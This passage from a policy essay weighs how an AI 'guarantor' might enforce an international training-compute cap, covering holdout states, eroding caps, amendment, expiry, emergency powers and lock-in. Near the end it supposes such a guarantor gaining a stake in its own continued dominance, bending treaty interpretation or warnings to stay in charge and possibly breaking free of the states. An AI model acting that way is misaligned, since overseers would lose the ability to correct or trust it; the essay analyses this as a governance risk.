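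The ozone treaty was an unusually easy case, because most rich countries would have gained by banning the chemicals even if nobody else did. For climate change, Barrett expects that a threat of trade restrictions severe enough to make countries join would be hard to believe, and that the restrictions could start a trade war. He also asks who has the right to decide what an outsider should do and how much to punish it for refusing. A guarantor would make the threat easier to believe, because it could hold members to imposing the restrictions, but it would not settle who has the right to make those decisions.

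Members may also want to let outsiders in later. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, imagine two families on an island who both want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the cost, each gains 8. If one family refuses to contribute, the other does best to buy the poor cable and sell its neighbour access for 10. The buyer then gains 5, the family that refused gains 10, and both get the worse cable.

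For the same reason, a state might refuse to help pay for shared AI infrastructure, expecting the members to sell it access once the infrastructure was built. The guarantor could hold the members to a promise never to sell to latecomers on easy terms. It would have to enforce that promise even when every member and the latecomer wanted a deal, as with the pledge to wait for the tenth state.

Developers can also refuse, but a government that has signed a treaty can usually bind its own developers by law. Refusal matters more when the agreement is among the developers themselves, or when a company can move to a state that has not signed. If four leading companies paused training, a fifth could take their customers. The White House accord of September 2026 includes Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others need, so the signers could in principle put great pressure on a company outside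 the accord. But an agreement among companies to cut off a rival may violate competition law, and a guarantor that enforced it would be helping them cut off that rival.

### How one draft treaty treats outsiders

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, argue that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but did not enforce the halt on others, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They propose offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions if that fails.

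*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, has more detailed rules for outsiders. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Sales to outsiders of AI chips and the equipment to make them carry a "presumption of denial". Sales of other advanced chips to outsiders need authorisation, and the draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a process at least as fine as 28 nanometres, which dates from about 2011. The draft also encourages parties to use their intelligence services to look for dangerous AI work in countries outside the treaty.

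Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties may use sabotage and military force as a last resort, even against a state that has not signed. Except in emergencies, they must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft justifies sabotage and force as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers would deny that training a model is one.

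An outsider would be subject to these measures without any say in them. The draft sets up a 15-member council that can change the training limit by majority vote. Its chief official can change the limit immediately for up to 30 days. A party that thinks others have misused force can take the matter to the council, but the dispute procedure does not give an outsider that right.

A guarantor of this treaty would have duties towards outsiders even if it never attacked one. Each party promises to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop such work in states that have not signed. If one member bombed an outsider's data centre and another closed its airspace to the planes, the guarantor would have to decide whether the bombing was reasonable to determine whether the second member had broken its promise.

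### When one holdout can endanger everyone

An outsider that can train the dangerous model itself is a harder case than the outsider in the ten-state example, which only failed to pay. Suppose the ten parties to the compute treaty all stay below 10²⁸ operations, and an eleventh state, which has never signed anything, begins a training run of 10²⁹. Many experts think the resulting model could escape control and kill people everywhere, but the eleventh state disagrees.

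On the strictest view, the guarantor may not enforce the agreement against the eleventh state. This view follows Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty binds an outside state only if that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Article 38 allows a treaty's rule to bind outsiders if it becomes customary law, which requires wide practice by states that regard the rule as binding. Even then, a state that objected consistently while the custom was forming can usually remain exempt.

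The view that the guarantor should not impose the ten states' cap on an eleventh fits the proposal best, because the guarantor takes its goals from agreements and the eleventh state has made none. This limit also protects every government, since a guarantor that could impose the cap on the eleventh state could later impose some other majority's policy on any of the ten. The obvious drawback is that the guarantor might have to allow a disaster it could have prevented.

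A strict guarantor has one way to act, which is through the United Nations Security Council. Nearly all states agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when they joined the UN. In 2004 the Council used this power to order every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. If it ordered the eleventh state to stop, the guarantor could enforce that order because the state had already consented to the UN Charter. But any of the five permanent members could veto the order to protect itself or an ally, and two of them, the United States and China, lead the world in AI.

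Robert Nozick considered a similar case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined people without a government who hire private agencies to protect their rights. One agency comes to dominate an area, but a few independents refuse to join and insist on punishing wrongs themselves, by methods that the agency's clients consider unreliable. Nozick argued that the agency may stop the independents from using risky methods against its clients. But if this puts the independents at a disadvantage, the clients must compensate them, and the cheapest way may be to give them the agency's protection.

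In the eleventh state's case, this would allow the ten to stop the run as long as they compensated the state for its loss. They might give it the same share of the large states' AI benefits as the eight smaller members receive. They would not need the state's consent. Critics such as the economist Murray Rothbard objected that nobody can know how much compensation is enough unless the recipient agrees to the amount.

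It is also unclear whether Nozick would require any compensation here. He thought that people who forbid an epileptic to drive owe that person compensation, because driving is an ordinary activity that matters a great deal in most people's lives. He did not think they owe it to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on others. A supporter of the cap will compare the run to Russian roulette. The eleventh state will reply that it wants only what the leading states already have, the ability to build the technology its economy will depend on. Whoever sets the compensation has to choose between these descriptions.

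Nozick used his argument to explain how a protection business could become a state without violating anyone's rights. In his account, once the agency restrains people who never hired it, and protects them in return, it has become a minimal state. A guarantor that restrained and protected the eleventh state in this way would no longer be only an enforcer of voluntary agreements, which supporters of the proposal may not want.

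On a third view, danger to others matters more than a refusal to sign. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that no government would refuse if it understood the threat, because building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill its own people too. If a leader still disagreed, a coalition of great powers could warn that they would treat any attempt to build one as a threat to their lives. Signatories would use force only if the warning failed.

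This argument is strongest if disaster is nearly certain, in which case few governments should need restraining. It is less convincing if the risk is moderate. Suppose the run has a 5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, which equals 400 million expected deaths. If the eleventh state has 80 million people, only 4 million of these are its own. Its leaders might understand the threat perfectly and still accept it for a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a state that believed in such odds might go ahead, but denies that these are the real odds. The guarantor would have to decide who was right about the odds before acting on this view.

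The nuclear record gives only limited support for using force on holdouts. If Anyone Builds It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, all three built nuclear weapons, and the treaty's members have tolerated their arsenals. Supporters of using force reply that one superintelligence is far more dangerous than a few more nuclear arsenals, so the members of an AI treaty could not safely be as tolerant.

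### Whether standing by is neutral

A guarantor that ignored the eleventh state would still affect how the other ten fare against it, because it would be holding them to their cap. In the payoff table for the arms race, two states that both race get 1 point each. If the guarantor makes A hold back while B, an outsider, races, A gets 0 and B gets 4. B is then better off, and A worse off, than if nobody had built a guarantor.

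Treating everyone alike can also favor one side. In September 1991 the UN Security Council banned arms deliveries to all of Yugoslavia. When war broke out in Bosnia the next year, the Bosnian Serb forces had heavy weapons from the old Yugoslav army, while the Bosnian government had few. The ban applied to both sides, but it preserved the Bosnian Serb forces' advantage.

The ten states can remove the outsider's advantage without attacking it. They could write into the treaty that the cap lapses if any state, inside or outside the treaty, exceeds it. The guarantor would then only need to establish whether the eleventh state's run had passed 10²⁸ operations. In the payoff table, a lapse returns A and B to 1 point each. The prospect of a lapse also gives the eleventh state a reason to stay under the cap, if it prefers that to an open race against ten rivals. But if the training itself is dangerous,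 allowing ten more states to do it increases the danger.

Supporters of a strict guarantor can fairly say that it is neutral in the sense that matters to them, because it follows a rule its founders chose before anyone knew who would refuse and makes no choice of its own when an outsider appears. The founders made that choice instead when they decided that the ten states must bear the risk. If they had told the guarantor to stop any run above the cap anywhere, they would have decided that the outsider must give up its plans. Neither rule leaves both sides where they would have been without a guarantor.

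The strict rule combined with trade limits seems the better choice for most refusals. The guarantor would hold members to their promises about chips and payments, publish what it knew about the outsider's data centres if the treaty allowed it, and let governments decide whether to use force. They might decide badly, but people could at least hold some of them to account.

That division of labour works only if the governments still have forces of their own. Under the bolder version of the proposal, the great powers hand their weapons to the guarantor. If an outsider then began a training run that the signers thought could kill them, they would have no forces to stop it. A guarantor limited to agreements among the signers would not act either, even if the outsider's system might later overpower the guarantor. States would therefore have to agree on a rule for outsiders before disarming. If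 the rule banned an observable act, such as a training run above 10²⁸ operations anywhere in the world, the guarantor would only have to judge whether it had happened, but would still be imposing the cap on states that had refused it.

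## When an agreement is kept but proves inadequate

Even if every state joined the compute treaty and none broke it, it could still fail, because better training methods would let developers do more and more within the cap of 10²⁸ operations.

### How long a fixed cap would last

Suppose that when the states sign, it would take 10³⁰ operations to train a model that could design a new pandemic virus. This is 100 times the cap. If better methods divide the computation needed by *r* each year, the number of years until such a model fits under the cap is:

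log 100 ÷ log *r*

The last column of the table shows how low the cap would have to be after five years to keep its original effect.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until the model fits under the cap | Cap needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 17.6 years | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

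Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed perform 10²³ operations in about ten weeks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored, so at the tenfold rate its inspectors would be inspecting the wrong sites within five years.

Researchers disagree widely about the true rate. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 that covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages of training, and found a yearly fall of 16- to 60-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. *A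 Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has a median of about tenfold, but its individual estimates range from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls the method unreliable.

At the low end of the estimates, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that core training algorithms have improved by only about 30 per cent a year since 2018, and that better data explains much of the remaining progress. This does little to make the cap adequate, because a model is just as dangerous whether its abilities come from better data or better algorithms.

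A more hopeful argument is that the cap might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs grow. If developers stopped scaling up, they would stop getting gains of this kind. But the finding rests on small experiments that the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger, and Epoch AI points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. A cap of 10²⁸ would also let training runs keep growing at first. The largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by early 2026, and at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year they would take almost three years to reach the cap from there.

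The newest evidence is OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text they have not seen, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This is measured by loss, which falls as prediction improves. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

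These figures do not give a value for *r*, because loss falls both when developers use more computation and when they use it better. The jump may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, suggests that two years of delayed research reached OpenAI's models all at once, together with spare computing power. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of model capabilities show no such jump. METR's tentative explanation for this discrepancy is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

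If the compute needed to train the virus-designing model falls between twofold and sixtyfold a year, the model would fit under the cap within one to seven years. The states could not safely wait until then to react. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that a state might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The states therefore have to lower the cap before anyone trains the dangerous model. Barnett also expects that governments would have to restrict some AI research for restraint to last more than a few months, and the ten states' treaty does not do this.

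### Cruisers instead of battleships

A limit can also fail because the parties start competing in something it doesn't cover. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which stopped a race to build battleships. It limited battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. Other warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but a navy could build as many as it liked.

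All five navies were soon building cruisers at or near those limits. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers too, but failed because the British wanted many small ones and the Americans wanted fewer large ones. They agreed on limits in London in 1930, with a separate allowance for cruisers whose guns were no bigger than 6.1 inches. Japan then designed large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after the treaties lapsed. Japan had also begun a small aircraft carrier in 1929, because the Washington treaty did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less.

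Some navies also cheated by building cruisers heavier than 10,000 tons. A guarantor could have weighed the ships and stopped that, but it would have had to approve every cruiser within the limit. The treaty was still worth having, since it prevented a battleship race for more than a decade, and the cruisers were smaller and cheaper than battleships. With AI, competition might not move to something safer.

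A dispute from late 2026 shows how companies might keep to an agreement that proves inadequate. Pachocki proposed that companies use loss to set shared limits. A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a compute cap, because a better pretraining method lowers the loss and so counts against the limit. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected on Anthropic's behalf that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Companies facing a limit on loss would have more reason to work on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

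An agreement could be kept and still do very little to limit AI progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss at GPT-4's level would have done little to slow the company's progress in that time.

The ten states' cap counts all the operations in a training run, including those used for reinforcement learning, but not the operations a model uses to work on a question after training. Models often do better if they work for longer, so developers at the cap would have a reason to compete by increasing the operations used per question.

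### Changing the terms

The ten states can avoid leaving repairs to the guarantor by agreeing on how to amend the treaty themselves. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. If nine states lowered the cap to 10²⁶ and the tenth refused, the tenth could still go up to 10²⁸. The nine would then probably not lower the cap, so the most reluctant state would in effect decide, as it would if updates to the chips' rules needed every state's signature. The guarantor would have nothing to judge, but the treaty could become useless while the states negotiated.

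The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has a faster procedure. Its parties can "adjust" the timetable for a chemical that the treaty already controls. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. About six months later, the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. In 1987 the parties had agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline to 1996.

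If the ten states copied this rule, with the large and small states as the two groups, a new cap would need seven votes, including those of five small states and both large ones. Each large state would have a veto, because a majority of a two-state group requires both states.

The Montreal procedure can change a treaty's existing limits but cannot extend the treaty to new subjects. Many manufacturers replaced the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The parties could not add these by adjustment, so they negotiated an amendment in 2016, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The ten states could use adjustments to lower the cap, but they would need a new agreement to limit research or the time that models spend on a question. A country that dislikes an ozone adjustment can leave the treaty with a year's notice. If a guarantor could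 hold states to every future adjustment, they would be more likely to insist on a veto before signing.

An automatic formula would avoid votes. The treaty might divide the cap by three each year, for example. If the computation needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, then after five years a model at the cap would be as capable as one that needed about 400 times the original cap at signing. If it fell only 1.3-fold a year, a model at the cap would be only as capable as one that needed a sixty-fifth of the original cap at signing, and the states would have given up a great deal of harmless work. The guarantor can apply such a formula without any judgment, but this also means that it would not correct a bad one.

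The states could have the guarantor measure the rate instead. But published estimates differ so much partly because researchers use different methods, so whoever picked the method would effectively set the cap. The states could also agree on the method at the signing. Each year, inspectors might find the smallest training run that had produced a model able to pass a fixed set of tests, and the cap would fall in proportion. A developer with a better training method would then have a reason to hide it.

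### Expiry dates and exits

An expiry date forces the parties to a treaty to review its terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined how an agreement between the NATO states and China to cap training compute might end. None of the nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties Finke surveyed contained a test for when its purpose had been achieved. They mostly covered what happens if a state wants to leave early.

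Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and the parties would have to accept them. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four months' notice.

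This plan keeps the important choices with governments, because the organisation proposes conditions but cannot impose them. It mainly guards against restrictions that outlast the danger, but a fixed cap is likely to become too loose while the danger remains. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, it falls 243-fold in five years. Finke accepts that a compute cap alone does not stop progress. The parties would therefore need a way to tighten the cap during the five years as well as to relax it afterwards.

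An agreement can also expire while its limits are still useful. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two governments extended it by five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump declined to extend the limits and called for a new, modernised treaty. Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

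New START's expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time since 1972. A guarantor would have stopped enforcing the treaty that day, whatever it expected to happen next, because negotiators had chosen the date in 2010.

Withdrawal clauses let each state decide for itself whether to leave an agreement. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, either side could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The United States gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states, and left six months later. If the ten states adopted such a clause, the guarantor could hold a departing government to the cap only until the notice period ended. If the guarantor could reject a government's reasons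 for leaving, it would be deciding what that country's supreme interests were.

Finke bases the four months on a case in which an outsider starts building a data centre large enough to rival the parties' own. The fastest builders had completed such a site in about four months, so the parties could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead.

Even a simple notice period can cause a dispute. In 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that only the one remaining day had to pass. Many governments have never accepted that it left properly. To know whether North Korea was still bound, a guarantor would have had to decide whether the days before the suspension still counted.

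Some treaties also have escape clauses, which let a state suspend its duties without leaving. The Washington treaty allowed a country to suspend most of its obligations during a war that, in its own opinion, affected its naval defence. Such a clause might persuade a government that would otherwise refuse to sign for fear of having to comply in an emergency. But if each state can declare its own emergency, the clause is as easy to use as a right to withdraw.

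If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention normally prevents a state from withdrawing unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Article 62 contains a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

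Better training methods would probably fail this test, since everyone expects them. They also leave the states' duties unchanged, because staying under 10²⁸ operations becomes no harder, though it achieves less. The International Court of Justice read the article strictly in its 1997 ruling on Hungary's attempt to abandon a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary pointed to the end of communism, the project's worse economic prospects and new environmental knowledge, but the court held that these changes were not enough.

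Finke thinks Article 62 might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. But a successful claim only lets a state suspend the treaty or leave it. It cannot lower a cap that is too high, so the states would go from a weak limit to none.

### Repairing the treaty or enforcing it as written

Suppose the states have chosen one of these procedures and it has failed. Four years after the signing, the guarantor calculates that the next model allowed under the cap has a one-in-five chance of escaping human control. The states are deadlocked, five against five, over whether to lower the cap. The guarantor can either lower it, making a policy judgment on behalf of ten governments that could not agree on one, or leave it in place and allow a risk that it could have removed.

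Supporters of a strict guarantor can reply that the states would have faced the same model without a guarantor, and were free to lower the cap. This is fair when the guarantor merely fails to help. But suppose the model does escape, and the only known defence is another model that takes 2 × 10²⁸ operations to train. Two states begin training it, and the guarantor stops them because they are about to break the cap.

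Without a guarantor, those states could have broken the treaty and apologised afterwards. Governments can always do this today if a treaty becomes ruinous, which protects them from their own drafting mistakes. Guaranteed enforcement removes that protection. The guarantor must therefore either repair the treaty, which means making policy, or carry out an instruction that every party would now regret.

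Reading the treaty more flexibly would not solve this, because an interpreter can use a treaty's purpose to decide what "training run" means, but not to change the figure 10²⁸.

### Warnings

A guarantor could warn the parties that the treaty is failing without changing it. The governments would still make every decision, but with better information. In the example, a warning two years earlier might have prevented the deadlock, because states can agree on a lower cap more easily before any of them has a model that the new cap would forbid.

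Even when it only issues a warning, the guarantor has to decide how bad a problem must be before it speaks up, which dangers to mention and how confident to sound. Governments that rely on it for enforcement would find its advice hard to ignore, as they would if it suggested a figure in a negotiation. It could also honestly report the same evidence in ways that suggest different conclusions. From the evidence of 2026, it could report that pretraining had sped up sevenfold or that general capabilities showed no break in trend.

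The parties can remove much of this discretion by ordering the same report every three months. It might list the smallest training run that passes each of a fixed set of tests, with the range of uncertainty and no recommendation. The parties could also require the ten states to vote on the cap after every report. The Washington treaty required a conference after eight years to consider whether technical developments called for changes, but eight years would be far too long for AI.

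Reports can also help the wrong people. If the guarantor announced that 10²⁷ operations were now enough to train a model that could design a pandemic virus, every developer would know that such a model was feasible. The guarantor might tell only the ten governments, but they include the governments most able to use the information.

### Emergency powers

The parties could also let the guarantor change the training limit for 30 days, a power that MIRI's draft treaty gives to an official. The guarantor could then lower the limit on the day it found the danger, and the states could use the month to negotiate.

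People have long known the risks of emergency powers. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for a specific task, usually for no more than six months, and for about three centuries they nearly always gave up the office on time. But in 44 BC Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take emergency measures, which the parliament could cancel. When the parliament cancelled a set of economic decrees in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued them in a new form. Governments then increasingly ruled by decree until Hitler took power.

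In the German case, the person who used the power could also dissolve the body meant to check it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that emergency powers should end automatically unless legislators renew them every two months or so, by majorities that rise from a simple majority to 60, 70 and then 80 per cent. For the ten states, a lower cap might last 30 days without a vote, then need six votes for another two months, then seven, then eight. A small minority could eventually end the emergency, and the guarantor could not prolong it.

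Somebody still has to decide that an emergency exists. If the states decide by vote, the emergency power is just a quicker way to amend the treaty, and a deadlock will block it. If the guarantor decides, it is choosing how much danger justifies overriding the agreed cap. The states can avoid both problems for dangers they foresee by naming the trigger in advance. For example, the cap could fall to a tenth of its level for 60 days whenever any model passes a specified test of its ability to copy itself and evade shutdown. The guarantor would then only have to judge whether a model had passed.

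For unforeseen dangers, the parties could limit the guarantor to ordering pauses, with no power to order new projects, seize property or raise the cap. A pause is not neutral, but a 30-day pause would usually do little lasting harm. Stopping the defensive model in the earlier example would be an exception, so the states would also need a quick way to lift the cap, perhaps by seven votes within a day. The guarantor would still make some policy, but only for a month at a time, and any minority large enough to block a renewal could then undo it.

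### Agreements that last too long

A treaty that is hard to change might also last far longer than the parties should want it to. The AI-run institutions that *AGI and Lock-in* describes could pursue their goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Computers can copy a goal without errors, an institution can store the copies in many places, and AI staff need not retire or change their minds. An institution with unchallenged economic and military power could also prevent anyone from building a rival. It would then last until it met a stronger alien civilisation or ran out of usable resources, unless its goals required it to end sooner.

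This is a claim about what would be possible, not a forecast. It also depends on solving the problem of giving AI systems the intended goals, and on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution. But great powers that handed their weapons to a guarantor would more or less be agreeing to set up such an institution. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that some stability may be needed to preserve things like liberal democracy, but warns that poorly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential risk.

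Early mistakes can be moral as well as technical. In 1713 Spain granted Britain a thirty-year contract to supply its American colonies with 4,800 enslaved Africans a year. Both governments considered this an ordinary commercial privilege. If they had founded a permanent guarantor, they would not have included slavery in their list of forbidden purposes, and the guarantor might have enforced contracts like this for as long as anyone wanted to sign them. Today's governments probably have moral blind spots too.

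Requiring unanimity for amendments would not give much protection. If each of ten states has an independent 90 per cent chance of supporting a correction, all ten will support it only 35 per cent of the time. With 190 states, the chance is about two in a billion. With an expiry date, the agreement instead ends unless enough states want to keep it. That default is better for rules that may contain serious mistakes, but dangerous for a limit that prevents a catastrophe, as the end of New START suggests. The ten states could let most of the treaty expire every five years and keep a lower cap in force until they had voted to replace it.

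### When everyone asks to be released

Suppose all ten states ask the guarantor to stop enforcing the cap. They have decided that the economic benefits of larger models are worth the risk, and the guarantor calculates that they are badly wrong. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows parties to end a treaty by common consent, and a guarantor that takes its goals from the parties has to comply.

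The reason for having a guarantor also supports this conclusion. If all ten states now prefer to race, they no longer have a commitment problem for the guarantor to solve. A guarantor that refused would impose its own view of acceptable risk on every government that created it.

The case for refusing is that the states may have wanted protection from their own later decisions. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release while the Sirens sing. The ten governments might likewise have feared that a frightened or greedy successor, or one with a persuasive AI adviser, would give up the cap. People in states outside the treaty would also bear the risk without any say in the request.

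But Odysseus was one man giving an order for one short voyage, while a treaty lasts through many governments, and voters in 2045 may reasonably ask why officials from 2026 should overrule them. If the guarantor tried to judge whether a unanimous request was wise, or what the founders would have thought of it, it would again be choosing between people's goals.

A waiting period is a better answer. The treaty could require all ten states to make the request twice, six months apart, with a vote in each legislature both times. The guarantor would only have to check the dates and the votes. This would protect the states from a panic or briefly following bad advice, but not from a mistake they kept making. It would also delay release when the states were right to want it, and states that needed a larger model to defend themselves might not have six months.

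## Keeping the enforcer strong enough and within its role

A waiting period protects the ten states only if the guarantor is strong enough to stop a state from leaving early and restrained enough to let all of them leave when the period ends. The stronger the guarantor is, the less the states can do if it refuses to let them leave.

### Staying ahead of every rival

A guarantor that controls weapons, or most of the world's chips, works only while nobody can defy it. It has to be stronger than the two large states combined, since they might agree to break the treaty and split the gains. It also has to stay stronger, because a state that expects to outgrow it in three years can start planning its breach now.

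Another superintelligence is the most likely thing to outgrow the guarantor. Suppose the guarantor starts out ten times as strong as any other system, and a state outside the treaty doubles the strength of its own system every six months. The outsider catches up in about 20 months if the guarantor stays as it is, but needs more than six years if the guarantor doubles its own strength every eight months. The guarantor can therefore either grow, using chips that the parties may never have promised it, or hold the outsider back.

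Holding the outsider back means controlling a state that has not signed the treaty. The case for acting against dangerous holdouts was that their systems might kill people. This reason applies even if the outsider's system is safe, because a system that could overpower the guarantor would make the treaty unenforceable.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest that if the risk of catastrophic coordination failures grows, it may be better to develop AI in a way that gives some actor a decisive advantage. That actor could then stabilise the world if necessary, by centralising control of a dangerous technology or by watching for anyone about to misuse it.

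The same thing could happen without a treaty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if progress is fast enough, the first project to build human-level AI could go on to stop everyone else from developing superintelligence, through sabotage, persuasion or force. The project would then be a world government in practice. Countries outside it might see this coming and steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack. Forethought therefore wants the project to give them major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Building a guarantor would alarm outsiders for the same reasons.

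The guarantor probably has to be a larger model than the cap in the ten states' own treaty allows if it is to outmatch anything developers may legally train, so the states would have to exempt it. Even if they train it with 10³⁰ operations, a developer could legally match it in two years at the tenfold yearly rate of progress described earlier. To preserve its lead, the states would then have to let it grow or lower the cap.

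This would give the guarantor a stake in the treaty's terms. Interpreting "training run" strictly, or warning early that the cap was too high, would help it stay in charge. The states could not easily tell whether it did either for their sake or its own.

A supporter of the proposal can answer that having a reason to act against outsiders doesn't give the guarantor permission to do so. The builders could instruct it to leave outsiders alone and to announce in advance when it will no longer be able to enforce the treaty. But if everyone knows the guarantee will run out in 20 months, a state that wants to race in month 21 will start preparing now, and so will its rival. The guarantee would be weakest when an outsider was about to win the race, which is when the parties would most want to break the treaty.

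The argument is much weaker against designs that spread enforcement out. A chip that blocks or reports forbidden runs works inside its own data centre, whatever an outsider builds elsewhere. An agent that refuses to breach a treaty doesn't have to overpower anyone either. These designs require most advanced chips to carry the right hardware, which pressures the parties to keep other chips away from outsiders. But refusing to sell a state chips is milder than destroying its data centres, since nobody owes it the chips.

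If an outsider builds a superintelligence anyway, guarded chips and obedient agents will not protect the parties, who will have to defend themselves. Any guarantor that works by being the strongest therefore involves some control without consent. States can avoid that control by choosing a weaker design, but they then bear the risk of an outsider's superintelligence themselves.

### The power to enforce and the power to take

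The political scientist Barry Weingast described the basic dilemma in 1995. A government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Similarly, a guarantor that can make a large state pay its debts can also make it pay more than it owes.

Two years later Weingast published a model of what restrains a ruler. A ruler can safely abuse some subjects by sharing the proceeds with the rest. Suppose the guarantor, or whoever controls it, takes 10 points from each of three small states and gives 2 points to each of the other seven. Stopping it would take eight states, so the three victims can't do it alone, and each state that resists loses a point. Each of the other seven does better by not resisting, unless it expects to be a victim later and expects the others to resist too.

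Weingast argued that a constitution helps by making clear to everyone in advance which acts are abuses, so that they all react to the same act. The ten states would therefore want the guarantor's violations to be as easy to detect as their own. They could more easily unite to enforce a rule that the guarantor may never seize money without a published ruling than a rule that it must be fair.

In *A Theory of the State* (2002), the economist Yoram Barzel argued that people create an enforcer with this much power only after they have organised themselves well enough to act together against it. They need to organise first because an enforcer that already has the power can stop them from doing so.

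Barzel's condition leaves a narrow range for the guarantor's strength. Suppose two large states have a strength of 30 each and eight small states have 5 each, for a total of 100. The guarantor needs more than 60 to restrain the two large states if they cheat together. If it has 65, all ten states can still overcome it by acting together. But the guarantor could break free with the help of just one large state, because the two would have 95 together and the other nine states only 70.

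Real strength does not add up this neatly, and a superintelligence might find a weapon that made such calculations irrelevant. Under the bolder version of the proposal, the states would not meet Barzel's condition at all, because they would have handed over their means of resisting.

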